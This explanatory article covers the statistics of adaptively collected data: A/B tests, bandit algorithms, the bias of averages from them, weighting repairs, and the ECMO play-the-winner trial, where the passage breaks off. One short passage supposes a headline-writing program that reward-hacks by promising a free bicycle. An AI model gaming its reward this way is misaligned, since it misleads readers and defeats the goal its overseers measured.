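# Designed Experiments and Data That Learning Systems Generate by Acting: Online Learning, Robot Exploration and Game Play Compared

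## What separates a designed experiment from data a learner generates

In statistics, a designed experiment collects data to answer a stated question, using a rule for assigning actions that someone fixes before seeing any outcome. The standard case is a trial that randomly gives each patient a drug or a placebo. Machine learning has made learner-generated data common too. These are data that a system produces by acting while it learns from them. A program that picks advertisements, a game-playing program and a robot arm can all learn this way, and what such a system has learned so far affects what it does next.

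Data from a designed experiment and data a learner generates look alike in a spreadsheet, where each row holds a situation, an action and a result. But the conclusions an analyst can draw depend on how the actions were chosen.

### Two headlines, four records

Suppose a website's staff have written two headlines, A and B, for a guide to buying a bicycle, and they want to know which one draws more clicks.

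They could look at what the editor has done so far. This gives observational data, which is data recorded without the analyst or a learner choosing the actions. Suppose 10% of visitors click on days when cycling is in the news and 4% on other days, whichever headline they see, and both kinds of day bring equal numbers of visitors. The editor prefers B for news days, so runs it on four in five of them but on only one in five other days. B then gets clicks from 8.8% of its viewers and A from 5.2%, although the headlines are equally good.

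They could instead toss a fair coin for every visitor. Web companies call this an A/B test, a designed experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a product. Both headlines then get the same share of visitors from news days, apart from chance, and both click rates come out near 7%.

The coin's odds could also change during the test. It starts fair, and after every 1,000 visitors the staff shift its odds by ten percentage points towards the headline with the higher click rate, never going past 80–20. They write down this rule and the stopping date before the first visitor arrives. This is an adaptive experiment because assignment depends on earlier outcomes, by a rule that someone wrote down in advance.

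Finally, they could let a program choose the headline and give it a reward of 1 for each click. A reward is the number a learner tries to make large. The program follows a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation, usually with some randomness. Here the policy is to show the headline that is leading so far to nine in ten visitors and the other headline to the rest. Showing the trailing headline is exploration, which means taking an action for what it may reveal and not only for its expected reward. The program runs for as long as the guide is online.

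### The probability of a record

A little notation makes the difference exact. At step *t* there is a situation *x*ₜ (what the site knows about the visitor), an action *a*ₜ (the headline) and an outcome *y*ₜ (click or no click). Write *h*ₜ for everything that happened before step *t*. The probability of the whole record is then a product with three factors for each step:

P(record) = ∏ₜ p(*x*ₜ | *h*ₜ) × p(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ, *h*ₜ) × p(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *h*ₜ)

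The middle factor is the assignment probability, which is the chance that the chooser takes a particular action given everything seen so far. Jacko (2019) uses the same kind of factors in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, a survey of the two-option problem across several disciplines. He multiplies the probability that a subject is assigned to an option by the probability that the subject then responds. His model has no factor for the situation because its subjects are interchangeable.

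In a fixed design such as the fair coin, the assignment probability is one half whatever earlier visitors did. In a learner's data it depends on past outcomes, sometimes strongly. Suppose four visitors see A, B, A and A in that order, and the program shows each headline once before its nine-in-ten rule starts. If the first visitor clicks and the second does not, A leads from then on, whatever the third visitor does. The program then picks A for the third and fourth visitors with probability 0.9 each time, or 0.81 for both. If instead the second visitor clicks and the first does not, B leads, and the same two choices have probability 0.1 each, or 0.01 for both. Moving one click from the first visitor to the second makes the same sequence of headlines 81 times less likely. Under the fair coin, the sequence has probability 1/16 in both cases.

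Only the outcome factors depend on the click rates that the staff want to know. The assignment probabilities therefore cancel when an analyst compares how well two guesses about those rates fit a given record. However, they do affect how an average would behave if the whole process were repeated, and simple averages from a learner's data are generally biased across such repetitions.

A learner's data do share one large advantage with an experiment's, which is that they come from interventions. The program chooses each visitor's headline using only the recorded history and a random draw. The editor's data lack this advantage. The editor chose headlines in response to the cycling news, which also affected clicks. If nobody recorded which days had cycling news, the outcome factor that an analyst estimates for B mixes the headline's effect with the effect of the news. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983)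 proved that adjusting for a single number, the propensity score, is enough to remove the bias due to all *observed* characteristics. The propensity score is the assignment probability given a unit's recorded characteristics, so adjusting for it does not address bias from characteristics missing from the record.

A learner's data can lose the advantage in the same way. For example, the program might use each visitor's browsing history to pick a headline, and an engineer might later delete that history from the data to protect privacy. Or a member of staff might override the program on certain days without recording it. In either case, the choice depended on something missing from the record. If that also affects clicks, the analyst has the same problem as the editor, despite having more data.

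### Five questions that place a dataset

The example suggests some questions to ask about any record of actions and outcomes. One is who or what chose the actions, which could be a person using judgement, a random device, or a program that learns. The answer to this question alone separates observational data from the rest.

When the rule was set matters just as much. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) considered a statistician who tests whether an average is zero, using a threshold so strict that the test wrongly rejects a true zero about once in a thousand times. That error rate holds if the sample size is fixed. An experimenter who keeps sampling until the threshold is crossed will eventually cross it with probability 1, even though the true average is zero. Robbins did not think this required a cheat deceiving an honest statistician, since "the two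 are often the same person". He suggested agreeing on limits for the sample size beforehand and calculating the error rate with those limits in mind. The rows of data may be identical in the honest and the dishonest case, so inspecting them cannot show which it was.

Then there is purpose. Suppose that A really draws clicks from 6% of visitors and B from 5%. Over 10,000 visitors a fair coin shows B about 5,000 times, which costs about 50 clicks compared with showing A throughout. A program that held a 90–10 split in favour of A would give up about 10. Researchers call this quantity regret: the reward lost by not having chosen the best option every time. The saving of 40 clicks has a price, though. B now has 1,000 views in place of 5,000, and the standard error of the difference between the two click rates rises from about 0.46 to about 0.73 percentage points. With a true difference of one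 point, that turns a fairly clear result into a murky one. (This is for a constant split; a split that moves with the results brings the bias as well.)

Purpose also affects what can go wrong. If the program can write its own headlines, it may arrive at one that promises a free bicycle, which raises clicks but annoys readers. Raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Assigning headlines by a fair coin can also give a misleading answer if the measure is badly chosen, but it doesn't favour headlines that exploit the flaw.

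It also matters whether anyone recorded the assignment probabilities. An analyst who has them can give more weight to the views that the program was unlikely to produce. Otherwise, the analyst has to reconstruct the policy as it stood at each moment, which may be impossible after a few software updates. The record also needs coverage, meaning that it includes enough of the situations and actions about which someone wants a conclusion. If the program never shows B in the evening, the evening data provide no direct evidence about B. Coverage is a particular concern in offline learning, where a system learns from a fixed record without acting and so cannot collect the missing data.

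The headline records compare as follows.

| | Editor | Fair coin | Coin with preset shifts | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | A person | Chance, at constant odds | Chance, at odds that follow results | A learner, with some chance |
| When the rule is fixed | Never, in writing | Before the first visitor | Before the first visitor | At launch, unless engineers change it later |
| Purpose | A good page | To find the better headline | To find it while showing the worse one less | Clicks |
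| Assignment probabilities | Unknown | Known | Known | Known if someone logs them |

In all four, actions do not change later situations if each visitor comes only once, because the headline shown to one visitor has no effect on who arrives next. The first factor in the product, the probability of the situation, therefore does not depend on earlier actions. A learning problem with repeated choices among options, where the choices do not change later situations, is called a bandit. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the wider field of learning from reward by acting, where actions may also change later situations. For example, a robot that pushes a cup to the edge of a table must next deal with a cup at the edge. The headline problem also stops being a bandit if readers disappointed by B stop coming back.

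Once actions change situations, a learner influences two of the three factors: what it does in a situation and which situations it meets. Both change as it learns, so many RL methods train on on-policy data, which come from the current version of the policy being trained, and replace them after an update. In self-play, a program makes its own training data by playing against copies of itself, so the opponent's moves also come from the system that is learning.

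### Fisher and Wald, Thompson and Robbins

The idea that an experimenter should make assignments in advance and at random owes most to the British statistician Ronald Fisher, who developed it in the 1920s and 1930s, largely for agricultural trials. In his best-known example, from *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a lady claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. Fisher proposed giving her eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone who cannot taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly. This probability follows from the experimenter's random ordering of the cups and requires no theory of tea or tasting.

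Fisher's design also fixes the number of cups. Abraham Wald dropped that requirement during the Second World War, in work on industrial quality control. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a method that takes observations one at a time and, after each one, uses a rule chosen beforehand to decide whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or continue. Robbins explained that this method needs fewer observations on average than a test with a fixed sample size and the same risk of error. The outcomes determine when data collection stops, but not which action comes next.

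The other line of work began with the problem of acting before much data has arrived. William Thompson, who worked in Yale's pathology department and was interested in research planning, saw "no objection to the use of data, however meagre, as a guide to action" before more could be collected (*On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, 1933). He was thinking of cases where data come in slowly or the individuals being treated are valuable. His method, now called Thompson sampling, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. If there is an 80% chance, given the clicks so far, that A is better, the next visitor sees A with probability 0.8.

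Robbins took up the problem almost twenty years later, apparently without knowing of Thompson's papers, as Jacko notes. He asked how to choose between two coins of unknown bias when every head pays a dollar. Picking one coin at random and keeping it, or alternating between the two, ignores the results and can lose up to 50 cents per toss compared with always tossing the better coin. Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails uses only the latest result, but cuts the worst long-run loss to about 17 cents per toss. Robbins then gave a rule whose loss per toss shrinks to zero. It tosses each coin at preset, increasingly rare times (say coin A at tosses 1, 10, 100 and so on, and coin B at 2, 20, 200), and otherwise tosses the coin with the better average so far. The preset tosses are exploration, and they never stop, because a coin that did badly early on would otherwise never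 be tossed again.

He distinguished this aim from Fisher's. There is "no terminal decision to make", he wrote, and nobody estimates the difference between the coins at the end; the whole problem is how to draw the sample. Neither he nor Thompson used the word "bandit", an allusion to slot machines that Jacko traces to a 1956 paper. Jacko also quotes the British mathematician Peter Whittle's recollection that the problem wore out Allied analysts during the war so much that someone proposed dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

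An experiment can be both adaptive and designed. Robbins used the phrase "sequential design of experiments" in his title, and a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) lists sequential experimentation, with bandits under the same heading, among the research areas he created. In *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, Chernoff used "design" for problems in which the experimenter makes choices as data accumulate. An online textbook chapter, *Machine learning methods re-engineer how we design*, calls bandit algorithms the most common class of adaptive experimental designs. In Jacko's comparison of terms, a "design" in biostatistics is the same thing as a "policy" in operations research and a "strategy" in economics.

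An experiment is designed if someone fixed the *rule* in advance to answer a question, and that rule can refer to results that do not exist yet. Learner-generated data can therefore also come from a designed experiment. If the website's staff freeze the program's code, name the question and set a closing date before launch, the program's clicks are also the data of an adaptive experiment. If engineers instead adjust the code whenever they dislike the results, the clicks are still learner-generated data, but they no longer come from a designed experiment.

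### Optimal design and active learning

Some methods fall between designed experiments and the data a learner generates, because they use results or models to guide data collection but aim for knowledge rather than reward. The older of these is optimal experimental design, which chooses actions to make estimates as precise as possible for a given budget. Robbins used the simple example of estimating the difference between two population averages with a fixed total number of measurements. The experimenter should divide the measurements in proportion to the populations' standard deviations. If these are 3 and 1, then 75 out of 100 measurements should go to the more variable population, which gives the estimate a variance of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for an even split.

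That works if the experimenter knows the spreads. If not, the experimenter can estimate them from a pilot sample, which makes the design adaptive. A small pilot gives a poor estimate of the right split, but a large one leaves fewer measurements to divide. Robbins thought this dilemma was characteristic of all sequential design. He cited an early practical example from 1938, when the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis ran small surveys of the jute crop in Bengal to plan a large one.

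In active learning, because labels cost money, a model chooses which examples from a large unlabelled pool people should label, typically those it is most uncertain about. The usual goal is a better predictor. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) adapts the idea to estimating a quantity with a valid margin of error. Its procedure gives each example a known probability of being labelled, which is higher where the model's predicted error is larger. Every example contributes the model's prediction, and a labelled example also contributes a correction equal to the prediction error divided by the probability of labelling.

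To see why this works, suppose an example's true value is 0, the model predicts 0.9, and the probability of labelling it is 0.1. Nine times in ten nobody labels it, and it contributes 0.9. One time in ten someone does, and it contributes 0.9 − 0.9/0.1 = −8.1. On average it contributes exactly 0, the true value, even though the model was badly wrong. This guarantee depends on knowing the labelling probabilities and holds however poor the model is. The precision does depend on the model, because contributions that vary between 0.9 and −8.1 add noise, and a model that is confidently wrong about many examples produces wide margins of error. In some of their experiments, Zrnic and Candès needed less than a fifth of the labels that classical methods would have used for the same accuracy.

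## A two-option bandit: why its averages mislead and how to repair them

Two options and three trials are enough to show how a learner's averages can mislead. Options A and B each succeed half the time, but the learner doesn't know this. It tries each option once. If only one succeeds, the learner gives that option the third trial with probability 0.9. If both succeed or both fail, it chooses by tossing a fair coin. At the end, an analyst divides A's successes by the number of times A was tried, which is one or two.

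### Three trials, worked by hand

The first two trials have four possible outcomes, all equally likely.

| A's first trial | B's first trial | Chance that A gets the third trial | A's expected average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 0.9 | 0.775 |
| Failure | Success | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Success | Success | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Failure | Failure | 0.5 | 0.125 |

In the top row, A gets a second trial with probability 0.9, and its average then ends at 1 or 0.5, which is 0.75 in expectation. With probability 0.1 it gets no second trial and its average stays at 1. A's expected average in this row is therefore 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.775. The same calculation gives the other rows, and the mean of all four is 0.45. A's true success rate is 0.5, so its expected average is too low by 0.05, and so is B's.

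This happens because the learner seldom corrects a bad start. When A fails and B succeeds, nine times in ten A never gets another trial, so its average stays at zero. But a good start usually leads to another trial, which pulls the average back towards one half.

The individual trials are fine. If a thousand teams ran this experiment, A would receive about 1,500 trials in total and succeed in about 750, so the pooled success rate would be right. But each team divides by its own number of trials, which tends to be larger when A has started well. The mean of the thousand separate rates is about 0.45, because a team that tried A once counts as much as a team that tried it twice. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, express this as a formula:

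bias of an option's average = − Cov(average, number of trials) / E(number of trials)

In the example the covariance is 0.075 and the expected number of trials is 1.5, which gives −0.05 again.

The bias also depends on how strongly the learner favours the leader. If the leader gets the third trial with probability *p*, the bias is −(*p* − 0.5)/8. This is zero if a fair coin decides which option gets the trial, and −0.0625 if the learner always follows the leader. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, work through a very similar three-trial case and then prove a general result. After any number of trials fixed in advance, the average of every option, even the best one, is too low in expectation, unless the option's number of trials is unrelated to its results. The proof requires that raising an option's average, with everything else unchanged,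 never makes the algorithm less likely to pick it. It also requires that when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. With only two options, the first condition is enough. Many common algorithms, including Thompson sampling, meet both.

The bias can be large in short experiments. In one of Nie and colleagues' simulations, two options had true means of 1 and 0.75, and individual results had a standard deviation of 1. A learner that explored one time in ten had a bias of −0.25 after 16 trials, as large as the gap between the options.

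### Why the winner's average is usually too high

All of this concerns an option that the analyst names before seeing any data. In practice, people often want to know about the option that won. After one trial each, the better-looking option in the example has an average of 1 unless both trials failed, so its expected average is 0.75. After the third trial, its expected average is still 0.70, even though A and B each have an expected average of 0.45. These figures are consistent because the better-looking option is whichever of A and B happened to be lucky.

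The decision to stop can also push an average up, even when the choice of option at each step ignores the results. Suppose a learner alternates between A and B and stops as soon as A succeeds. A's average is then 1 if its first success comes on its first trial, 1/2 if it comes on the second, 1/3 if it comes on the third, and so on. If A's true success rate is 1/2, the expected value of this average is about 0.69.

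Shin and colleagues prove that these directions hold generally. Sampling an option more when it does well biases its average downwards, while stopping sooner because of good results, or reporting on the option with the best results, biases it upwards. If an algorithm does all three, the average it reports could be biased in either direction. The lil'UCB algorithm, which does all three, searches for the best option, stops once one option has had many more trials than the others, and reports that option. They show that the reported option's average is always too high in expectation.

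They also call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading because it might reassure practitioners that their averages understate the truth. The two papers don't disagree about the mathematics, and Nie and colleagues do mention that picking the best of several averages leads to an overestimate. But the criticism seems fair, given how people use bandit data. A company that launches the winning headline, for example, should expect a lower click rate than the one it measured.

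### UCB1, and what the bias does to tests

These biases shrink as the experiment gets longer, though sometimes very slowly. The algorithm UCB1 gives each option a score equal to its average so far plus a bonus of √(2 log *t* / *n*), where *t* is the number of the current trial and *n* is the number of trials the option has had. It then picks the option with the highest score, which can be high either because the option's average is high or because it has had few trials.

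Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate the size of the bias after *T* trials of UCB1. They measure it in standard errors, the natural unit because a conventional 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For any option other than a single best one, this standardised bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log *T*), so going from a thousand trials to a million reduces it by a factor of just 1.4.

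The bias may not matter much for an inferior option. UCB1 gives it few trials, so any estimate of its success rate is rough, and Wang and colleagues consider the small sample a bigger problem than the bias. For a single best option the bias is even smaller, and an analyst can safely ignore it. The bias is more troublesome when options tie for best. Even after hundreds of thousands of trials of each tied option, normally enough for a reliable estimate, the bias is still a noticeable fraction of the standard error. Because the options are equally good, small chance differences between their averages determine which one gets the next few thousand trials, and this links each average to its number of trials.

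Suppose a test of whether an option's true mean lies below some standard is set up to give a false alarm 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with three options tied for best, UCB1 raises the false alarm rate to about 6.8% after 1,000 trials, and the rate is still about 6.6% after 10,000. A test of whether the mean lies *above* the standard gives too few false alarms, which also makes it worse at detecting a real improvement. In a two-sided test, the extra false alarms on one side offset the missing ones on the other, so the total stays close to 5%.

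These percentages come from a formula, not from simulated or real data. They show the problem near its worst, because the calculation assumes normally distributed results with a standard deviation of 0.99, and the theorem covers UCB1 only up to a standard deviation of 1. Successes and failures scored as 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. If the formula holds roughly for them too, the false alarm rate would be closer to 5.9%. Exact ties are rare, but Wang and colleagues conjecture that options very close to a tie behave the same way.

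Comparing two options can be worse. Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, describe how an option that looks bad by chance early on gets fewer trials and so stays "frozen" at its low average. The other option keeps collecting data, and the gap between them looks larger than it should. When they applied an ordinary one-sided t-test to bandit data from two identical options that each succeeded 70% of the time, 10.8% of the results were false positives, more than twice the intended 5%. The false positive rate also varied with the options' shared success rate, so no single adjusted threshold would work for every success rate.

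### Weighting by the assignment probability

The best-known repair is inverse probability weighting, which *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes as standard for adaptive designs. Each time the learner picks A, the analyst divides the result by the probability of picking A on that trial. When the learner picks B, the trial counts as zero for A.

On the third trial of the example, A is picked one time in ten after a bad start, and a success then counts as 1/0.1 = 10. After a good start, A is picked nine times in ten, and a success counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A succeeds half the time whenever it is picked, so its expected score is 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 after a bad start and 0.9 × 0.5 × (1/0.9) = 0.5 after a good one. Both equal A's true success rate, so the estimate is unbiased whatever happened earlier.

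The drawback is higher variance, because a score that is nearly always 0 but occasionally 10 is very noisy. The third trial's score has a variance of about 1.64, compared with 0.75 if a fair coin had chosen the option. If the learner chose the leader on the third trial with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the variance would be almost 13.

Weighting removes the bias, but it can easily add enough noise to make the estimate less accurate. A's first trial was certain to happen, so its result needs no weighting, and averaging it with the weighted score from the third trial gives an unbiased estimate of A's success rate. This estimate has a mean squared error of about 0.47, compared with only about 0.19 for the plain average, even counting its bias. In simulations by Nie and colleagues of a learner that explored one time in ten, weighting likewise had between 2.4 and 4 times the squared error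 of the plain average. An analyst who wants one good guess at a success rate may therefore do better with the biased average. Weighting has a stronger case when the aim is a valid test or interval, or when many estimates will later be combined, since combining them reduces the noise but not the bias.

Weighting also requires every option to have had some chance of being picked. Apart from any random tie-breaking, UCB1's next choice is fully determined by the record so far. An option's assignment probability is then either 1, so the weight changes nothing, or 0, so there is no result to weight. If the learner in the example always followed the leader, A would never get the third trial after a bad start, and the expected weighted score would be 0.375, which is further from the truth than the plain average.

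### Better guesses and better weights

An augmented estimator reduces the noise with the same correction that Zrnic and Candès use in active learning. It uses a guess at A's success rate in place of the model's prediction, and A's trials in place of the labelled examples. The guess can be any number computed from earlier trials. With a guess of 0.5 in the example, the variance of the third trial's score falls from 1.64 to 0.94. If the guess is A's first result, which is 0 or 1, the variance stays at 1.64. The method therefore helps once there is enough data for a decent guess.

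Augmentation does not solve another problem. Conventional confidence intervals assume that an estimate would follow a normal distribution if the experiment were repeated many times. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, simulate a case in which this assumption fails. Two identical options share the first half of a long experiment equally, and the option that is then ahead gets 90% of the second half. Each of an option's weighted scores in the second half has a variance of about 1.1 if the option was ahead at halfway and 10 if it was behind. Over the whole experiment, the estimate is almost twice as spread out in runs where the option was behind at halfway as in runs where it was ahead. Mixing the two kinds of run gives a distribution with a sharp centre and heavy tails, and more data doesn't change its shape. The assignment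 probability never falls below 0.1, so extreme probabilities are not the cause.

Hadad and colleagues take a weighted average of the augmented scores, giving less weight to scores from trials in which the option was unlikely to be picked. In the simplest version, the weight is proportional to the square root of the assignment probability. A score's variance is roughly proportional to one over that probability, and multiplying the score by the square root of the probability cancels this. Every trial then contributes about the same variance however the early results turned out, which restores the average's normal distribution. In the two-stage case, a trial at probability 0.9 gets three times the weight of a trial at 0.1. Because the weights depend on the results, they bring back a little bias, but it disappears as the experiment grows.

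They tested the method on three options, using Thompson sampling with a minimum assignment probability that shrank over time. Conventional intervals around the plain average missed the true value far too often when the options were equal or nearly equal. The adaptively weighted intervals had roughly the right coverage, even for a clearly inferior option with only about 50 results out of 100,000 trials. But the plain average often had the smaller squared error, particularly when the options differed a lot.

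To use this method, the analyst must know the assignment probabilities, which must not shrink too fast, and the length of the experiment must be fixed in advance. The people or cases must also be independent draws from a population that does not change, a condition that is hard to meet on a website over several months. A design-based analysis, like the one in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, avoids that last assumption. It estimates effects only for the units in the experiment and treats their possible outcomes as fixed, so only the assignments are random. Its conclusions therefore don't automatically extend to next year's visitors.

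Nie and colleagues tried two other repairs, both of which change how the learner collects data and so cannot be applied to an existing dataset. The first takes two results from the chosen option each time, using one to guide the learner and the other for the estimate. This removes the bias, but in the simulations with one-in-ten exploration it raised the squared error by 23% to 35%, because half the data go unused in the estimate. The second, their own method, adds a known amount of randomness to the learner's choices and then fits a statistical model that takes the choices into account. This cut the squared error to between 52% and 94% of the plain average's, but it requires knowing the exact selection rule.

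### Batches, stability and intervals that allow stopping

Many learners update in batches rather than after every trial. A health app, for example, might adjust its messages once a week, after hearing from thousands of users. The assignment probabilities stay constant within a batch, so each batch is a small randomised experiment. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) therefore takes the difference between the options' averages in each batch, divides it by that batch's standard error, and only then combines the batches. In a batch of 100 users, an even split gives a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, and a 90–10 split gives 0.33. Dividing by the standard error gives the differences from even and uneven batches the same distribution, so it no longer matters that earlier luck decided the split.

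Pooling the raw results does not work here, as Thompson sampling with two tied options shows. After the first batch, the algorithm computes the probability that A is better. A larger batch makes the chance difference between the averages smaller, but it also makes the algorithm more sensitive to small differences, and the two effects cancel. However large the batch, the computed probability is about equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the options are tied, the pooled difference is not normally distributed even with unlimited data. If one option is better, the probabilities stabilize and the ordinary analysis works in the long run.

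The batch-wise method assumes large batches and a minimum probability of choosing each option. Some clinical trials also set such a minimum. Unlike many other methods, it still works if users gradually lose interest and every option's success rate falls by the same amount, because the difference between options within each batch stays the same.

The ordinary analysis is valid without repair in large samples if the design is *stable*, which means that the ratio of each option's number of trials to a number that could have been calculated beforehand approaches 1. UCB1 is stable even when the options tie, but Thompson sampling is not, because its split between tied options stays random. Stability guarantees only that the problem disappears eventually, which can take a long time, given the slow rate that Wang and colleagues found for UCB1.

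Shen, Zenati and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments*, relax the condition for learners that also use information about each person. Such a learner may collect plenty of data about some kinds of choice and erratic amounts about others. The paper shows that the data need to stabilize only in the respect that matters for the question. When they do, the ordinary estimator is also the most precise one, and inverse weighting makes it worse. Whether to weight therefore depends on the algorithm and the question, and weighting everything as a precaution can reduce precision.

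None of these methods lets the analyst check the results each day and stop when they look convincing. Robbins, who had warned about this problem, later helped develop one solution, the confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each point in time, built so that with 95% probability *all* of them contain the true value. The analyst can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. Hadad and colleagues point out that these intervals can be built around the plain average, need no assignment probabilities, and remain valid for deterministic algorithms such as UCB1. They require some outside knowledge about the results, such as their range, and are often wide because they must hold for every possible stopping time.

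Li and colleagues propose a repair that also works for deterministic algorithms and lets researchers keep their usual test. The researcher assumes that the options are identical and estimates their shared distribution of results from all the data. They then run the same bandit algorithm many times on simulated options with that distribution, recording the test statistic each time. The new threshold is the value that the statistic exceeds in only 5% of these runs. In the case where the ordinary t-test had a false positive rate of 10.8%, this lowered the rate to 4.9%. The researcher must be able to rerun the algorithm, and "no difference" must mean that the options have the same distribution of results, not just the same average.

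### Low regret or precise estimates

All the repairs can use only the data the learner collected, and a learner with low regret collects little about the options it rejects. Suppose A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, and the experiment has a million trials. An even split gives B half a million trials. It yields about 50,000 fewer successes than choosing A throughout, and it estimates the gap between the two success rates with a standard error of 0.001. By Wang and colleagues' approximation, UCB1 gives B only about 2,500 trials. Its regret is about 250 successes, 200 times smaller than the even split's, but its standard error is about 0.01, ten times larger.

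That trade-off works very well for deciding which option to use, since a gap of 0.1 is still obvious. It works less well for someone who needs to know B's success rate precisely, perhaps because B is much cheaper. It would be worse still for a researcher who wants to know how B performs among older users and finds that only a few dozen of them saw it.

The bias follows a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues show that, within a family of algorithms that generalises UCB1, the standardised bias multiplied by the square root of the regret approaches a constant. Halving this bias by exploring more therefore roughly quadruples the regret.

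For weighting methods, this trade-off limits how quickly exploration can fade. Suppose the probability of assigning an unfavoured option is allowed to fall in proportion to *t*^(−α) at trial *t*, so that it stays constant if α is 0 and falls as 1/*t* if α is 1. An option that starts at probability 1 and then follows this floor gets about 200 of the first 10,000 trials with α = 0.5, and about 50 with α = 0.7. Hadad and colleagues' guarantee requires α to be below 1. An algorithm with the lowest possible rate of regret gives inferior options only about log *T* of *T* trials, which corresponds to α = 1, just outside the range that the guarantee covers.

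Personalised choices are harder to evaluate than single options. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, note that earlier methods for evaluating a given policy from such data required α to be no more than about 0.5. Their method allows any α below 1. It estimates how much better the best policy in some set would do than a baseline, such as assigning everyone at random. For each person, it learns a policy from the data on everyone before them, then tests that policy on that person using inverse weighting.

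Whitehouse and colleagues applied the method to an adaptive experiment on job assistance in Jordan. The original analysts had used a model that assumed a single best policy, and concluded that matching the type of help to the individual improved employment. Without that assumption, Whitehouse and colleagues generally got more cautious estimates of the benefit, but they still found that personalisation helped Syrian refugees. It is encouraging that a conclusion from adaptive data could survive a stricter analysis, but the reanalysis was possible only because the experiment had kept assigning people at random with known probabilities.

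How much regret a study should accept depends on how valuable its answer is. Li and colleagues suggest asking researchers to assign a cost to each additional participant, then searching for the algorithm and sample size that best balance that cost against better outcomes during the study. In their simulations, studies designed this way improved participants' outcomes and needed only slightly more participants than an even split. Without such tuning, a standard bandit algorithm such as Thompson sampling can need many more participants to reach the same statistical power.

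### When actions change later situations

Reinforcement learning makes it harder even to define what the analyst should estimate. A headline has a definite success rate, but when a robot can push a cup left or right, the value of pushing left depends on what the robot does afterwards. Because that behaviour changes as the robot learns, the analyst has to ask about a complete policy instead of a single action.

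Weighting then has to account for whole sequences of choices. Suppose a robot chose between two actions by flipping a fair coin at every step, and the analyst wants to know how well it would do by pushing left ten times in a row. Only about one sequence in 1,024 matches, and each match gets a weight of 1,024. For twenty steps, the weight is over a million. A minimum probability of 5% per action, though adequate in a bandit, allows a ten-step sequence's probability to be as low as about one in ten trillion. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, but it would be zero in nearly every real dataset.

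Analysts can avoid these enormous weights by assuming that the current situation contains everything relevant about the past. They can then make much better use of the data by combining pieces of different sequences, for example by learning from one run how the cup got to the edge of the table and from another what happens to cups at the edge. But the answer is wrong if the description of the situation omits something relevant, such as how worn the gripper is. In a bandit, analysts could remove the bias using known assignment probabilities, without any model of how the outcomes arise. With sequences of actions, they must often choose between an assumption that may be false and an estimate that is too noisy to use.

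The batch-wise approach carries over fairly well to tasks that end naturally and restart from similar conditions, such as board games. Each game is one trial, its final score is the outcome, and a batch is all the games played between two policy updates. A robot that works continuously without a reset provides only one long sequence. If an early accident kept the robot on one side of the room, it affects every later step, even if there are a million of them, and there is no second run for comparison.

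## Two kinds of clinical trial in which treatment followed earlier results

In medicine, regret can mean a patient's death. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) reports the results of a trial that began at the University of Michigan in October 1982. The trial tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) on newborns whose lungs were failing so badly that doctors expected at least 80% of them to die. In ECMO, a pump draws blood from the body, passes it through an artificial lung and returns it, so that the baby's own lungs can rest.

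ECMO had looked promising in earlier, uncontrolled use, in which 28 of 40 dying babies who weighed more than 2 kg at birth survived. The team felt compelled to run a randomised trial but did not want to withhold a possibly life-saving treatment from half the babies. They therefore chose the randomised play-the-winner rule, which they said nobody had yet used in a clinical study.

### The urn, ball by ball

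The rule works like drawing from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. For each baby, someone draws a ball at random, gives the baby that treatment and puts the ball back. The urn then gains another ball of the same kind if the baby survives, or one of the other kind if the baby dies.

| Baby | ECMO balls | Conventional balls | Ball drawn | Chance of that draw | Outcome |
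|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ECMO | 1/2 | Lived |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Conventional | 1/3 | Died |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | ECMO | 3/4 | Lived |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | ECMO | 4/5 | Lived |
| 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 1 | ECMO | 5/6 to 9/10 | Lived |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | ECMO | 10/11 | Lived |

Every outcome added an ECMO ball, because a survival on ECMO and a death on conventional treatment both counted in ECMO's favour. The team had decided beforehand to stop randomising once the urn had gained ten balls of one kind, and to use only the better treatment from then on. The urn gained its tenth ECMO ball after the tenth baby. Two more babies then received ECMO, and both lived.

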